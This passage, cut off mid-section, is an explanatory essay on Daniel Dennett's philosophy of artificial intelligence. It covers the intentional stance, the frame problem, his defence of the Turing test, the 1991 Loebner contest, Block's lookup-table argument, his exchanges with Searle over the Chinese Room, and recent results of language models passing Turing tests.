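# Daniel Dennett on artificial intelligence before 2015: the Turing test, strong AI and the Cog robot

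## What did Dennett mean by saying that a machine could have beliefs?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University and directed its Center for Cognitive Studies. He wrote on consciousness, free will and evolution, and he treated artificial intelligence as part of his subject. From the 1970s on, he argued that a machine could in principle have a mind, but he doubted that anyone would build one soon. He argued with AI researchers, wrote for them, and at one point worked with them. In *The attentional spotlight*, Bryson (2006) recalls his direct part in building Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

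Dennett explained why he had spent decades among AI researchers in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 essay for the journal *Daedalus*. Philosophers had long asked how a physical thing can get knowledge of the world through perception and then use it to act successfully. Dennett thought the same question would do as a definition of AI. Most of his fellow philosophers did not welcome the AI researchers, and his main example was a debate at Tufts in March 1978. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked AI, and two researchers, Roger Schank and Terry Winograd, defended it. Schank was writing programs that used a large, untidy store of everyday facts to understand ordinary language. The critics began by calling this a conceptual mistake. By Dennett's account, Chomsky eventually conceded that the mind might really work through thousands of makeshift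 devices, but said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting". It could interest him if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or if it had no laws at all and was a subject for novelists. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that psychology might also turn out to be like engineering.

Dennett sided with Minsky. Natural selection works by tinkering, so he expected the mind to be a gadget, elegant in places and full of makeshift fixes elsewhere, and he thought armchair reasoning was a poor way to study it. A philosopher who claims to have proved some design impossible may only have failed to imagine it. An AI researcher can find out by trying to build it. A program that must run on a real computer can disappoint its author, which a thought experiment rarely does. Dennett was sure that most of the scepticism about particular AI projects would prove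 justified in time.

Three terms are useful for understanding Dennett's theory. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something. A belief that there is milk in the fridge, for example, is about the milk and the fridge. (The word doesn't refer specifically to acting on purpose.) *Functionalism* is the view that something is a mind because of what its parts do, whatever they are made of. *Strong AI* is the philosopher John Searle's name for a claim he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Dennett's account of belief is functionalist in spirit, but unusually, it starts with somebody trying to predict what a thing will do next.

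### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett uses the example of a person playing chess against a computer. He describes three strategies, or "stances", that the person could use to predict the computer's next move.

From the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state, tracing the electrical energy through every circuit until the printer types out a reply. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, because a computer has far too many physical variables. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, they can predict that an unplugged computer will not answer without using a theory of chess.

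From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics and predicts the machine's move from how it is supposed to function. With a copy of the program, he can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move, provided that nothing breaks. He can treat the machine as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or work through it transistor by transistor. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

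In the remaining stance, the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the machine is rational, meaning only that its design is about as good as it could be for its goals. He lists the goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the constraints (the rules) and the information the machine has (the position on the board, and perhaps his own weakness for trading knights against bishops). Then he works out the best move and predicts that the machine will make it. The prediction fails if the machine breaks, if the program plays worse than he assumed, or if he cannot find the best move himself. Often, though, it is the only prediction he can get. Dennett says that a player may always refuse to treat a computer this way "and accept its checkmates".

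It is then a small step to call the machine's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. In 1971 Dennett dismissed the question of whether the machine really has them. He defined an "intentional system" as anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and left open whether the ascriptions are literally true. In *True Believers* (1981) he claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. His critics attacked this much bolder claim.

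Dennett never thought the intentional stance explained how a system manages to be rational. In the 1971 paper he compares using it to taking out a loan. A theorist who speaks of "signals" or "messages" in the brain has assumed something clever enough to read them, and must later repay the loan by replacing that reader with plain mechanism. He thought AI researchers did this routinely. They start with a problem in intentional terms, such as getting the computer to consider the right information, and finish with a program, which is an answer in design terms. The stances therefore also serve as a research plan, which partly explains why he associated with AI researchers.

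### How little a thermostat needs

*True Believers* extends belief even to a thermostat. Dennett says one might grant it half a dozen beliefs, some about whether the room needs warming and some about whether the boiler is running. He admits that this is too generous, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other sensors and switches, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner state is about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler. At most, one can say that it believes some A is too F or too G.

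Dennett then imagines enriching the thermostat. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. More kinds of evidence can now produce each of its inner states, and more conclusions can draw on them. The device also becomes steadily harder to use for another job. The range of things its states could be about shrinks until, in practice, only one interpretation fits. At that point, Dennett holds, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He finds "no magic moment" in the progression from a thermostat to a human being. The differences are of degree, but they are so great that understanding the simple device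 is little help in understanding the complex one.

Searle and others would answer that such a device has only *derived* intentionality, because its states get their meaning from its makers or users, whereas people have *original* intentionality, because their thoughts have meaning in their own right. Dennett rejected the contrast. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is more sympathetic to him but proposes a stricter test for having beliefs, a "unity condition". Its example is an animal that seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, so describing what the animal wants and thinks unifies facts that physiology would treat separately. A thermostat would presumably fail this test, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. Losing that example would probably do little damage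 to Dennett's argument, which relies mostly on the enriched device.

### Is the belief only in the observer's eye?

Dennett distinguishes people, animals and chess computers from objects such as a lectern by what the intentional stance adds to our predictions. For people, animals and chess computers, it yields predictions that no other practical method can supply. It adds nothing for the lectern he is speaking from. We could suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put, but everyone knew that already. Dennett uses this example to answer the objection that, if prediction is all that counts, his theory seems to attribute beliefs to everything.

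The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that whether any other method of prediction is practical depends on who is predicting. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could forecast Wall Street particle by particle. They would have no need to think of us as having beliefs, just as engineers have no need to think of thermostats that way. Belief then looks like a useful fiction for observers with limited brains.

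Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone dial. But they do not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, which is a fact about the world regardless of who is observing it. In another example, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, discussing someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and cannot understand how the human did it with so little information. Dennett concludes that people are free to take up the stance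 or not, but its success or failure is an objective matter.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) bases his test for whether a pattern is "there" on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. If a picture is made of 900 dots, each black or white, listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a short rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions can describe it. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so ten strays add only about a hundred. By this test, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found it. Dennett printed six such pictures with varying amounts of noise. In the noisiest, listing the exceptions took at least as many bits as the rule saved, and he was reluctant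 to say there was a pattern at all, although the same program had produced all six.

His best case comes from the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. These rules are the grid's entire physics, and an observer can know all of them. Some shapes travel across the grid, and from such shapes one could in principle assemble a general-purpose computer, which could then play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate of about 10<sup>13</sup> cells for a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it; at a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres wide. An observer who recognises the chess player can forecast the next configuration by asking what White's best move is, instead of computing trillions of cells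 through hundreds of thousands of steps. This takes far less computation, even for an observer who knows the underlying laws completely.

Dennett called his position "mild realism". Fodor held that beliefs must match structures in the brain, written in something like a language; the philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to do away with beliefs altogether. Dennett thought that both views went beyond the evidence. He accepted that two observers may use different patterns to interpret the same woman's mind, both predict her well over the years, and yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even after the event, he says, there need be no deeper fact that settles which of them had her beliefs right. Many realists will find this hard to accept. Millhouse (2021) observes that it remains unclear how far the account is committed to realism, and suggests a stricter criterion, on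 which a system has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This is meant to exclude cases where the translation itself supplies the pattern. Dennett's reply does seem enough to answer the charge that any attribution of beliefs is acceptable. It leaves some questions about what a machine believes without a single right answer, but he did not think that every such question had one.

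### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett did not think AI was easy, even though a thermostat can nearly meet his standard for belief. *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a story that illustrates the difficulty. A robot, R1, has its spare battery in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working out how the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy listing thousands of implications to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

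All three suffer from the *frame problem*, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* credits Dennett with the first significant mention of it in philosophy, in 1978.

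The narrower problem arose in programs that planned by logical deduction. Such a program needs one rule stating that a blue block stays blue when someone moves it, another for when someone picks it up, and so on for every property and every action. It cannot assume that blue things always stay blue, because one of the actions may be painting. If it assumes that an action changes only what its description mentions, it repeats R1's mistake. Adding rules about relevance does not help either, because, as Minsky had pointed out, each new axiom in a logical system only permits more conclusions. The program still derives all the useless conclusions, along with the conclusion that they are useless.

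Dennett argues that more knowledge would not help. Even if R1D1 had the correct probability of every effect of every action, it would still have to find the effect that matters before the bomb goes off. People do this all the time without noticing. Someone making a midnight turkey sandwich relies on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also hold the knife. People overlook such facts when they introspect, which is why philosophers from Hume onwards missed the problem. Programmers had to face it because their machines started with no knowledge at all.

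Dennett thought the frame problem was everyone's problem, not just AI's, and he credited AI with discovering it. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Searle were tempted to conclude that it had doomed the field. Dennett had no solution, and he suspected that the solutions proposed at the time were "cognitive wheels", clever engineering with no counterpart in living brains, much as wheels have hardly any counterpart in animals.

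Later work on language models has tested ideas close to Dennett's. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. It ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, and much less accurately for weaker ones. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explicitly applies Dennett's criterion and counts the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as good evidence that they are intentional agents, whereas *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality people attribute to them.

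## Why did Dennett defend the Turing test, and what happened when he ran one?

Under the intentional stance, a machine has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts what it will do. The Turing test, which Dennett defended for decades, is also based on behaviour. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. He began with a parlour game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which. He then replaced one of the players with a machine. In the version best known today, the judge tries to tell a computer from a person.

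Shieber (1994) points out in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that Turing meant a pass to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine might be intelligent and still fail. Turing also predicted that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

Turing intended his test to be *unrestricted*, with any topic and any question allowed. A *restricted* test limits the topics or the judges' questioning. Dennett defended the unrestricted test, but the contest he later helped to run was restricted.

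### A test meant to end an argument

Dennett made his main case in a 1985 essay, *Can Machines Think?*, which he later reprinted with postscripts (2004). He thought philosophers had misunderstood Turing's purpose. In the central passage, which Firschein quotes in *Turing Tests* (1986), a message to an AI mailing list, Dennett says Turing designed the test "to be nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper". Turing wanted a test so demanding that even a determined sceptic would accept the result. Philosophers instead took it as an invitation to argue about definitions and imaginary counterexamples, which he had hoped to prevent.

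In *Turing's Brainchild*, his introduction to Turing's paper, Dennett calls the test scientific because whatever thinking is, it should have effects that we can observe. He did not regard the test as a definition of thinking, and he disliked the common complaint that it was behaviourist. He compares it to the net on a basketball hoop, which has nothing to do with what a basket is but lets everyone see whether the ball went in.

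Dennett thought a short typed conversation could be good evidence of intelligence. He relied on what he called the *quick-probe assumption*, that nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He explained it with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat quenelles for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them will almost certainly offer much more. Great Falls, Montana, could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but Dennett saw no reason why anyone would go to the trouble.

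Conversation is a good probe because ordinary sentences depend on so much unstated knowledge. Dennett borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, one of the AI researchers who had faced Chomsky and Fodor at Tufts. A city council refuses some demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence. Here "they" means the council, but if we change "fear" to "advocate", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so readers rely on what they know about councils and demonstrators to tell who "they" are.

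Dennett had also probed a program himself. Janet Kolodner, a doctoral student at Yale, had written CYRUS, which modelled the memory of Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, and answered questions as if it were Vance. It could answer a question about when his wife had last met the Israeli prime minister's wife. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it couldn't answer yes or no, although it handled similar questions well. He concluded that a sample of what a program does is a poor guide to what else it can do.

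A program's author can choose a demonstration that avoids its gaps, whereas the judge in an unrestricted test can look for them. Misleading demonstrations therefore don't necessarily count against the quick-probe assumption. But Dennett's argument needs judges who know how to look for the gaps, and it is much weaker without them.

Dennett never denied that a machine could pass the test in principle. *On Turing, his famous 'Test' and its implication* (Mealing, 2024) reports that in a postscript he even held that one could program self-consciousness into a computer, since the computer would only need to be able to distinguish itself from the rest of the world. Mealing objects that a smartphone can already do that when it works out its location by satellite. But the summary of the 2004 reprint refers to "how unlikely it is that any computer will ever pass it". Dennett thought people who called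 the test too easy had failed to imagine how hard it was.

### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block thought that a machine with no intelligence could pass the Turing test. McDermott (2013) sets out Block's argument in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The machine stores a table of every conversation that it and a judge could type in an hour in which its own side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that line, picks one at random and types the next line in it. After each reply from the judge, it searches again for the conversations that match everything so far, until the hour is up. Block says that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who compiled the table.

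Dennett answered that nobody could ever build the table because of *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possible conversations as they get longer. If the judge uses only the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary, and types exactly four words at a time, the machine must be ready for 850<sup>4</sup> openings, or about 5.2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Most of these are gibberish, but a judge is free to type gibberish. Over two turns the judge could type about 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> different things, and over three turns about 1.4 × 10<sup>35</sup>. A real judge has a far larger vocabulary and a whole hour. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, remarks that a rule-book of this kind would not fit in the universe even with one rule on every atom.

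Whether this reply is fair depends on what Block was attacking. He wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. One conceivable counterexample is enough for that, even if the universe is too small to hold it. Dennett was defending a practical test, so it matters that no judge will ever encounter such a machine. Block can therefore be right about the definition without giving a judge any reason to doubt that a machine that passes is intelligent.

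McDermott does not accept this compromise. Suppose that cognitive science one day produces a working computer model of a human mind. A mechanical procedure could convert that model into a table that gives the same replies at the same moments. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should be willing to attribute them to the table too, since the table is only a faster version of the same program that lasts for an hour. He concedes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with Block. Still, it is hard to be confident in intuitions about a table that large, and Dennett's case doesn't depend on McDermott's stronger claim.

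Robert French, a cognitive scientist, had the opposite complaint. French (1990) agreed that anything that passed the test would have to be intelligent, but doubted that a machine could pass, because the test detects something narrower than intelligence. For example, a judge can ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. People have no theory about this, but they tend to agree that it would be bad, because of associations they have picked up over a lifetime. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French argued that such "subcognitive" questions can even reveal physical differences between the candidates, and that no computer, however intelligent, could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

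French's argument does little harm to the test as Dennett understood it, because neither he nor Turing thought that failing proved anything. But it does make the test less useful. If French is right, passing requires so much that is unique to humans that we would learn nothing from the test about most intelligent machines anyone might build.

### Boston, November 1991

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston held what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $1,500 for the best program of the year and $100,000 for the first to pass the unrestricted test. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the contest through the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies. Dennett sat on the prize committee with the philosopher W. V. Quine and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist,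 was one of the referees and published a very critical account of the contest.

The committee knew that no program of the time had any chance in an unrestricted test, so it limited each program or person to a single topic and required the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computing. They were to talk with six programs and four people, but some rented equipment failed and only two of the people could take part. Each judge had about seven minutes per terminal instead of the planned fifteen. The judges then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

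The two people ranked highest on average. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", ranked highest among the programs. It worked much like ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Weintraub's program looked for trigger words and repeated the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped. When a judge mentioned the weather and said he was ready for some fun, the program replied with a stock line about the weather and asked why he needed to tell it that he was ready for some fun.

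Weintraub's best idea was to choose whimsy as his topic. Whimsy is a style of talking, so a program presented as whimsical can make no sense and still be on topic. Shieber compares this with PARRY, a program from the early 1970s by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, which simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, but evasions and non sequiturs are what one expects from a paranoid patient. At the press conference Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said that he would type gibberish and see if the program repeated it later. Both this and his next suggestion broke the rule against trickery.

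Ten judges each assessed six programs, and by Shieber's count they mistook a program for a person in eight of the sixty verdicts. Weintraub's program accounted for five of these mistakes, Colby's entry on troubled relationships for two, and a simulated seven-year-old for one. Some of the mistakes may have had little to do with the programs, because the organisers had told the judges to expect at least two people and there were only two. A judge who took one of them for a computer therefore had to count a computer as a person to reach two. Epstein thought this could explain at most two cases.

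Some judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, a human who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine. Shieber counts three such verdicts and Seibel counts two. One judge reasoned that no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

We can't learn much about the quick-probe assumption from this, because the rules prohibited such probing and the judges were not very good at it. Dennett defended the contest to Shieber by saying that it might teach something about social psychology, though he did not expect to learn much about AI from it for a long time. Shieber answered that the contest was not designed as a controlled experiment, and that there was already a large literature on how people behave when they communicate through computers.

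### Why Dennett resigned

Shieber names Dennett as head of the committee but doesn't say when Dennett took over. Dennett says in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that he was chair in the second, third and fourth years, which agrees with the three-year tenure given in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003). That would make him chair from the 1992 contest, which had only three programs. Weintraub won again with the same approach, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

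The serious AI laboratories stayed away from the competition, and Dennett thought they were right to, since winning took "too much Disney and not enough science". He and the AI researcher Daniel Bobrow drew up a new format based on figure skating, where competitors used to trace set patterns, the "school figures", before the free programme that audiences came for. Programs would first have to complete set tasks, such as working out what pronouns refer to or supplying the unstated premises of an argument. Those that did well would go on to a final where their makers could show them off. Dennett expected the change to eliminate all but the most dedicated hobbyists. Loebner rejected the format, and Dennett resigned as chairman because his opinion apparently did not deserve serious discussion.

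The Salon writer thought Dennett just wanted to shut out people outside the best laboratories, and that the laboratories had nothing to lose by entering except their pride. Dennett told him that a team which had spent years on real language comprehension would be foolish to enter a contest that a cheap trick could win. He compared it to entering a Ferrari in a race down a mountain, where the first car to drive off the cliff wins.

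Shieber doubted that any change of rules would help. He imagined a yearly prize in Leonardo da Vinci's day for the highest human-powered flight. Somebody wins with springs on his shoes, everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest, and after twenty-five years the judges announce that flight has made no progress. Meanwhile, the work that would eventually lead to aircraft is going on elsewhere, where the contest cannot measure it. Shieber thought that any test easy enough for current programs would reward tricks. He had seen this at the Message Understanding Conferences, where teams competed on narrow language tasks and relied more and more on spotting keywords. The school figures have the same problem. Pronouns like Winograd's are harder to fake than most tasks, but the programs of 1992 could not have understood them, so a contest would have measured which program faked them best. Shieber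 preferred to give the money to whatever research a panel of experts judged most original.

### The warning at the end of the essay

Firschein reports that Dennett's 1985 essay concluded that the unrestricted Turing test is strong enough "if well used" and that weakened versions of it "are everywhere in the air". Everyone who uses a program and comes away impressed has carried out a small, careless Turing test. Dennett ended the essay worried that people would overrate the understanding of shallow programs and trust them more than they should, which he considered a social problem as well as a philosophical one.

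The Loebner contest gave Dennett some evidence. According to Seibel, the organisers interviewed people who had answered the advertisement and had them chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no cable connection. Over half said afterwards that they had been talking to a person. ELIZA was then about twenty-five years old, and Weizenbaum had written at length about how easily it fooled people.

### How the forecast turned out

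Dennett's pessimism about machines passing the test looked justified for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that at the end of the twentieth century, the Loebner entrants were still nowhere near what Turing had predicted, and that fairly obvious questions exposed all of them.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, on any topic, and then choose the person. The 284 participants were students and paid online volunteers. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time. The figure was 56 percent for Meta's LLaMa 3.1 and 23 percent for ELIZA, which the researchers included for comparison. They had instructed both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without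 those instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36 percent of the time.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) objects to reading too much into results like this, since the five minutes and the 70 percent were Turing's prediction, not his standard. Dennett could have said the same. He had in mind skilled judges trying to expose the machine, and the fact that ELIZA can still win almost a quarter of the time suggests that these judges fell short of that. But he had also said that no computer was ever likely to pass. About twenty years after the reprint, one did, on an open topic and against real people, so his forecast was wrong, or at least far too confident.

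The quick-probe assumption, that whatever passes the test will be able to do many other intelligent things, holds up better. GPT-4.5 could also translate, write programs and explain a legal argument. Combinatorial explosion still matters too. By the arithmetic above, almost any conversation of more than a few lines is new, so a model has to compute its half, whereas Block's machine only looked its half up. This is a problem for Mealing's suggestion that the explosion may no longer matter because a modern program has a database that already contains the combinations it needs.

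The character instructions are more awkward for Dennett, because they doubled the model's score without making it any cleverer. The judges must have been responding largely to manner, which is close to French's complaint that the test detects what is human rather than what is intelligent. French, however, expected machines to fail for that reason. He did not foresee that a program could learn so many human associations by training on what people have written.

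Dennett lived to see the beginning of this. He told Tufts Now, in *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), that language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". By then his old worry about trust had become alarm. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, May 2023), he wrote that companies using AI to generate fake people were committing vandalism and should be legally liable. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling such fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted governments to outlaw making them, but feared it might already be too late.

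## How did Dennett answer Searle's case against strong AI?

Dennett thought a machine that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would have a mind, but John Searle thought a machine could pass it and understand nothing. Searle argued for this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with the Chinese Room thought experiment. Hauser, in *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), ranks it as perhaps the most influential argument against AI. Dennett attacked the argument in print at least seven times between 1980 and 1993.

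### The man in the room

Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked say he didn't, and a program with enough stored information about restaurants could give the same answer. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

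Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape, and then a third, with more rules about which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, and they call the symbols he hands back the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

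He later set out the argument in steps, using "syntax" for the form of symbols and "semantics" for their meaning:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols by shape.
2. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics and cannot produce it alone.
3. Minds have contents, so they have semantics.
4. Therefore, no program is sufficient by itself for having a mind.

The room is supposed to remind us that syntax does not produce semantics, since the man has all the syntax anyone could give him.

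Searle accepted that machines can think. He said that we are thinking machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He considered it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could have those powers. He denied only that running the right program is enough to make something think, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer is not enough to make anyone wet. He also thought that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is false for that reason alone. He was criticising John McCarthy, but the remark applies equally well to Dennett.

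### Who understands the Chinese?

The most common objection was the *systems reply*, which holds that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols does. Searle answered this in the original paper by imagining that the man memorises all the rules and symbols, does the work in his head and leaves the room. The man then contains the whole system, Searle argued, and still understands no Chinese.

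The journal published the paper with more than two dozen commentaries. In one of them, *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) dismissed the argument as "sophistry". His title mocked the idea that brains secrete understanding as glands secrete milk. Searle replied that he had never thought of intentionality as a fluid. He thought of mental states as brain states that the brain's structure both causes and contains.

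Dennett also varied the thought experiment. Searle had already considered a room inside a robot, where some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the limbs, though the man inside doesn't know it. Dennett asked what would happen if the robot were the man's own body. Searle said it depended on the details. If a rule told the man to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant, but then he would be learning Chinese, which is more than following the program. Without such clues, he would learn nothing. Searle's answer to this example is reasonable, but he still looks for understanding only in the man.

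Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) and added their own version of the systems reply. They said that Searle's casual mention of "a few slips of paper" had blinded him to how much the system would contain. But Searle had written "bits of paper". In his review of the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, he accused them of fabricating a quotation, repeating it five times and basing their argument on it.

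Dennett apologised in a letter to The New York Review of Books that June. He called the misquotation an accident and said that, once it was corrected, not another word or comma would need to change. He thought "bits of paper" was misleading too, because it makes the system sound hardly different from a man alone. A program that could pass any Turing test would be far larger than any that existed. Dennett suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, a system that might well have abilities that none of its parts had.

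Searle had some reason to complain, since "a few" implies a small program and he had never assumed one. But he also insisted that size was irrelevant, because a system as large as the Library of Congress could no more attach meanings to the symbols than the man could. If he was right about size, the misquotation doesn't matter much to either side.

They also disagreed about who does the understanding in ordinary cases. Dennett had said he understood English and his brain didn't. Searle thought this was like saying he digested pizza and his stomach didn't. Dennett told him to replace "digest" with "enjoy", because no part of a person enjoys pizza and it would be foolish to search for one that does.

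The systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument. The fact that the man understands no Chinese doesn't prove that the system understands none, even when the whole system is in his head, because much goes on in people's heads that they know nothing about. Searle can close the gap by saying that the system has only syntax, but then he relies on the premise that the room was supposed to support. But Dennett and Hofstadter had not shown that the system does understand Chinese. Searle complained that his critics inferred this from the quality of the answers, which assumes that the Turing test is a good test, the assumption he had set out to challenge.

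### What else could a brain do?

In the same letter, Dennett made another argument, about what he called "control powers". A program on a shelf does nothing, but a running program attached to the right equipment can really control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling it. Searle had admitted in conversation that a program could, in principle, control a human body in all its activities. Such a body would talk about its feelings and react emotionally just as we do. Yet Searle held that it might have no mind, because its hardware might lack the brain's power to cause mental states.

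Dennett asked where the effects of this extra power would show up. If they are physical, other people should be able to detect them in principle. If only the subject can detect them, Searle begins to look like a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is not physical.

Searle denied being a dualist. He said that neurons cause thirst and that thirst is also a feature of the brain, much as molecules cause the liquidity of water and liquidity is a feature of the water. He also did not find it strange for two systems to behave identically when only one has a mind. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles. But this comparison is flawed, because an engineer can open up both locomotives and see how they differ. If we opened the robot's head, we would find silicon instead of neurons, but we still would not know whether silicon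 can cause thirst.

Searle's favourite example was a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. The cans bang together in the pattern of the neurons in a thirsty brain, and at the end one pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle pointed out that on Dennett's view, this machine *must* be thirsty if its program, inputs and outputs are right. Most people find that absurd, and Dennett's 1982 letter did little to make it seem less so, though he gave a better answer in 1987.

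### Fast thinking

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, suggests that people accept Searle's conclusion partly because they confuse it with a more defensible claim. He labels Searle's claim (S) and the other (D):

- **(S)** No program by itself could ever produce mental states with content, as a brain does.
- **(D)** No digital computer, however one programmed it, could control behaviour as quick and intelligent as a normal person's, as a brain does.

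The two claims are about different causal powers of the brain. Dennett thought (S), as Searle meant it, was incoherent. He wasn't convinced that (D) was true, but he thought it would be foolish to bet against it. He also thought (D) was compatible with strong AI.

His case for (D) is about speed. He begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone had objected that such beings could not exist, because on a flat surface even five things can't all be wired to each other without wires crossing. But signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could compute anything, but it would be slow, and a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to act is not intelligent in any practical sense. Only speed relative to events matters. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times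 more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same amount and lose nothing.

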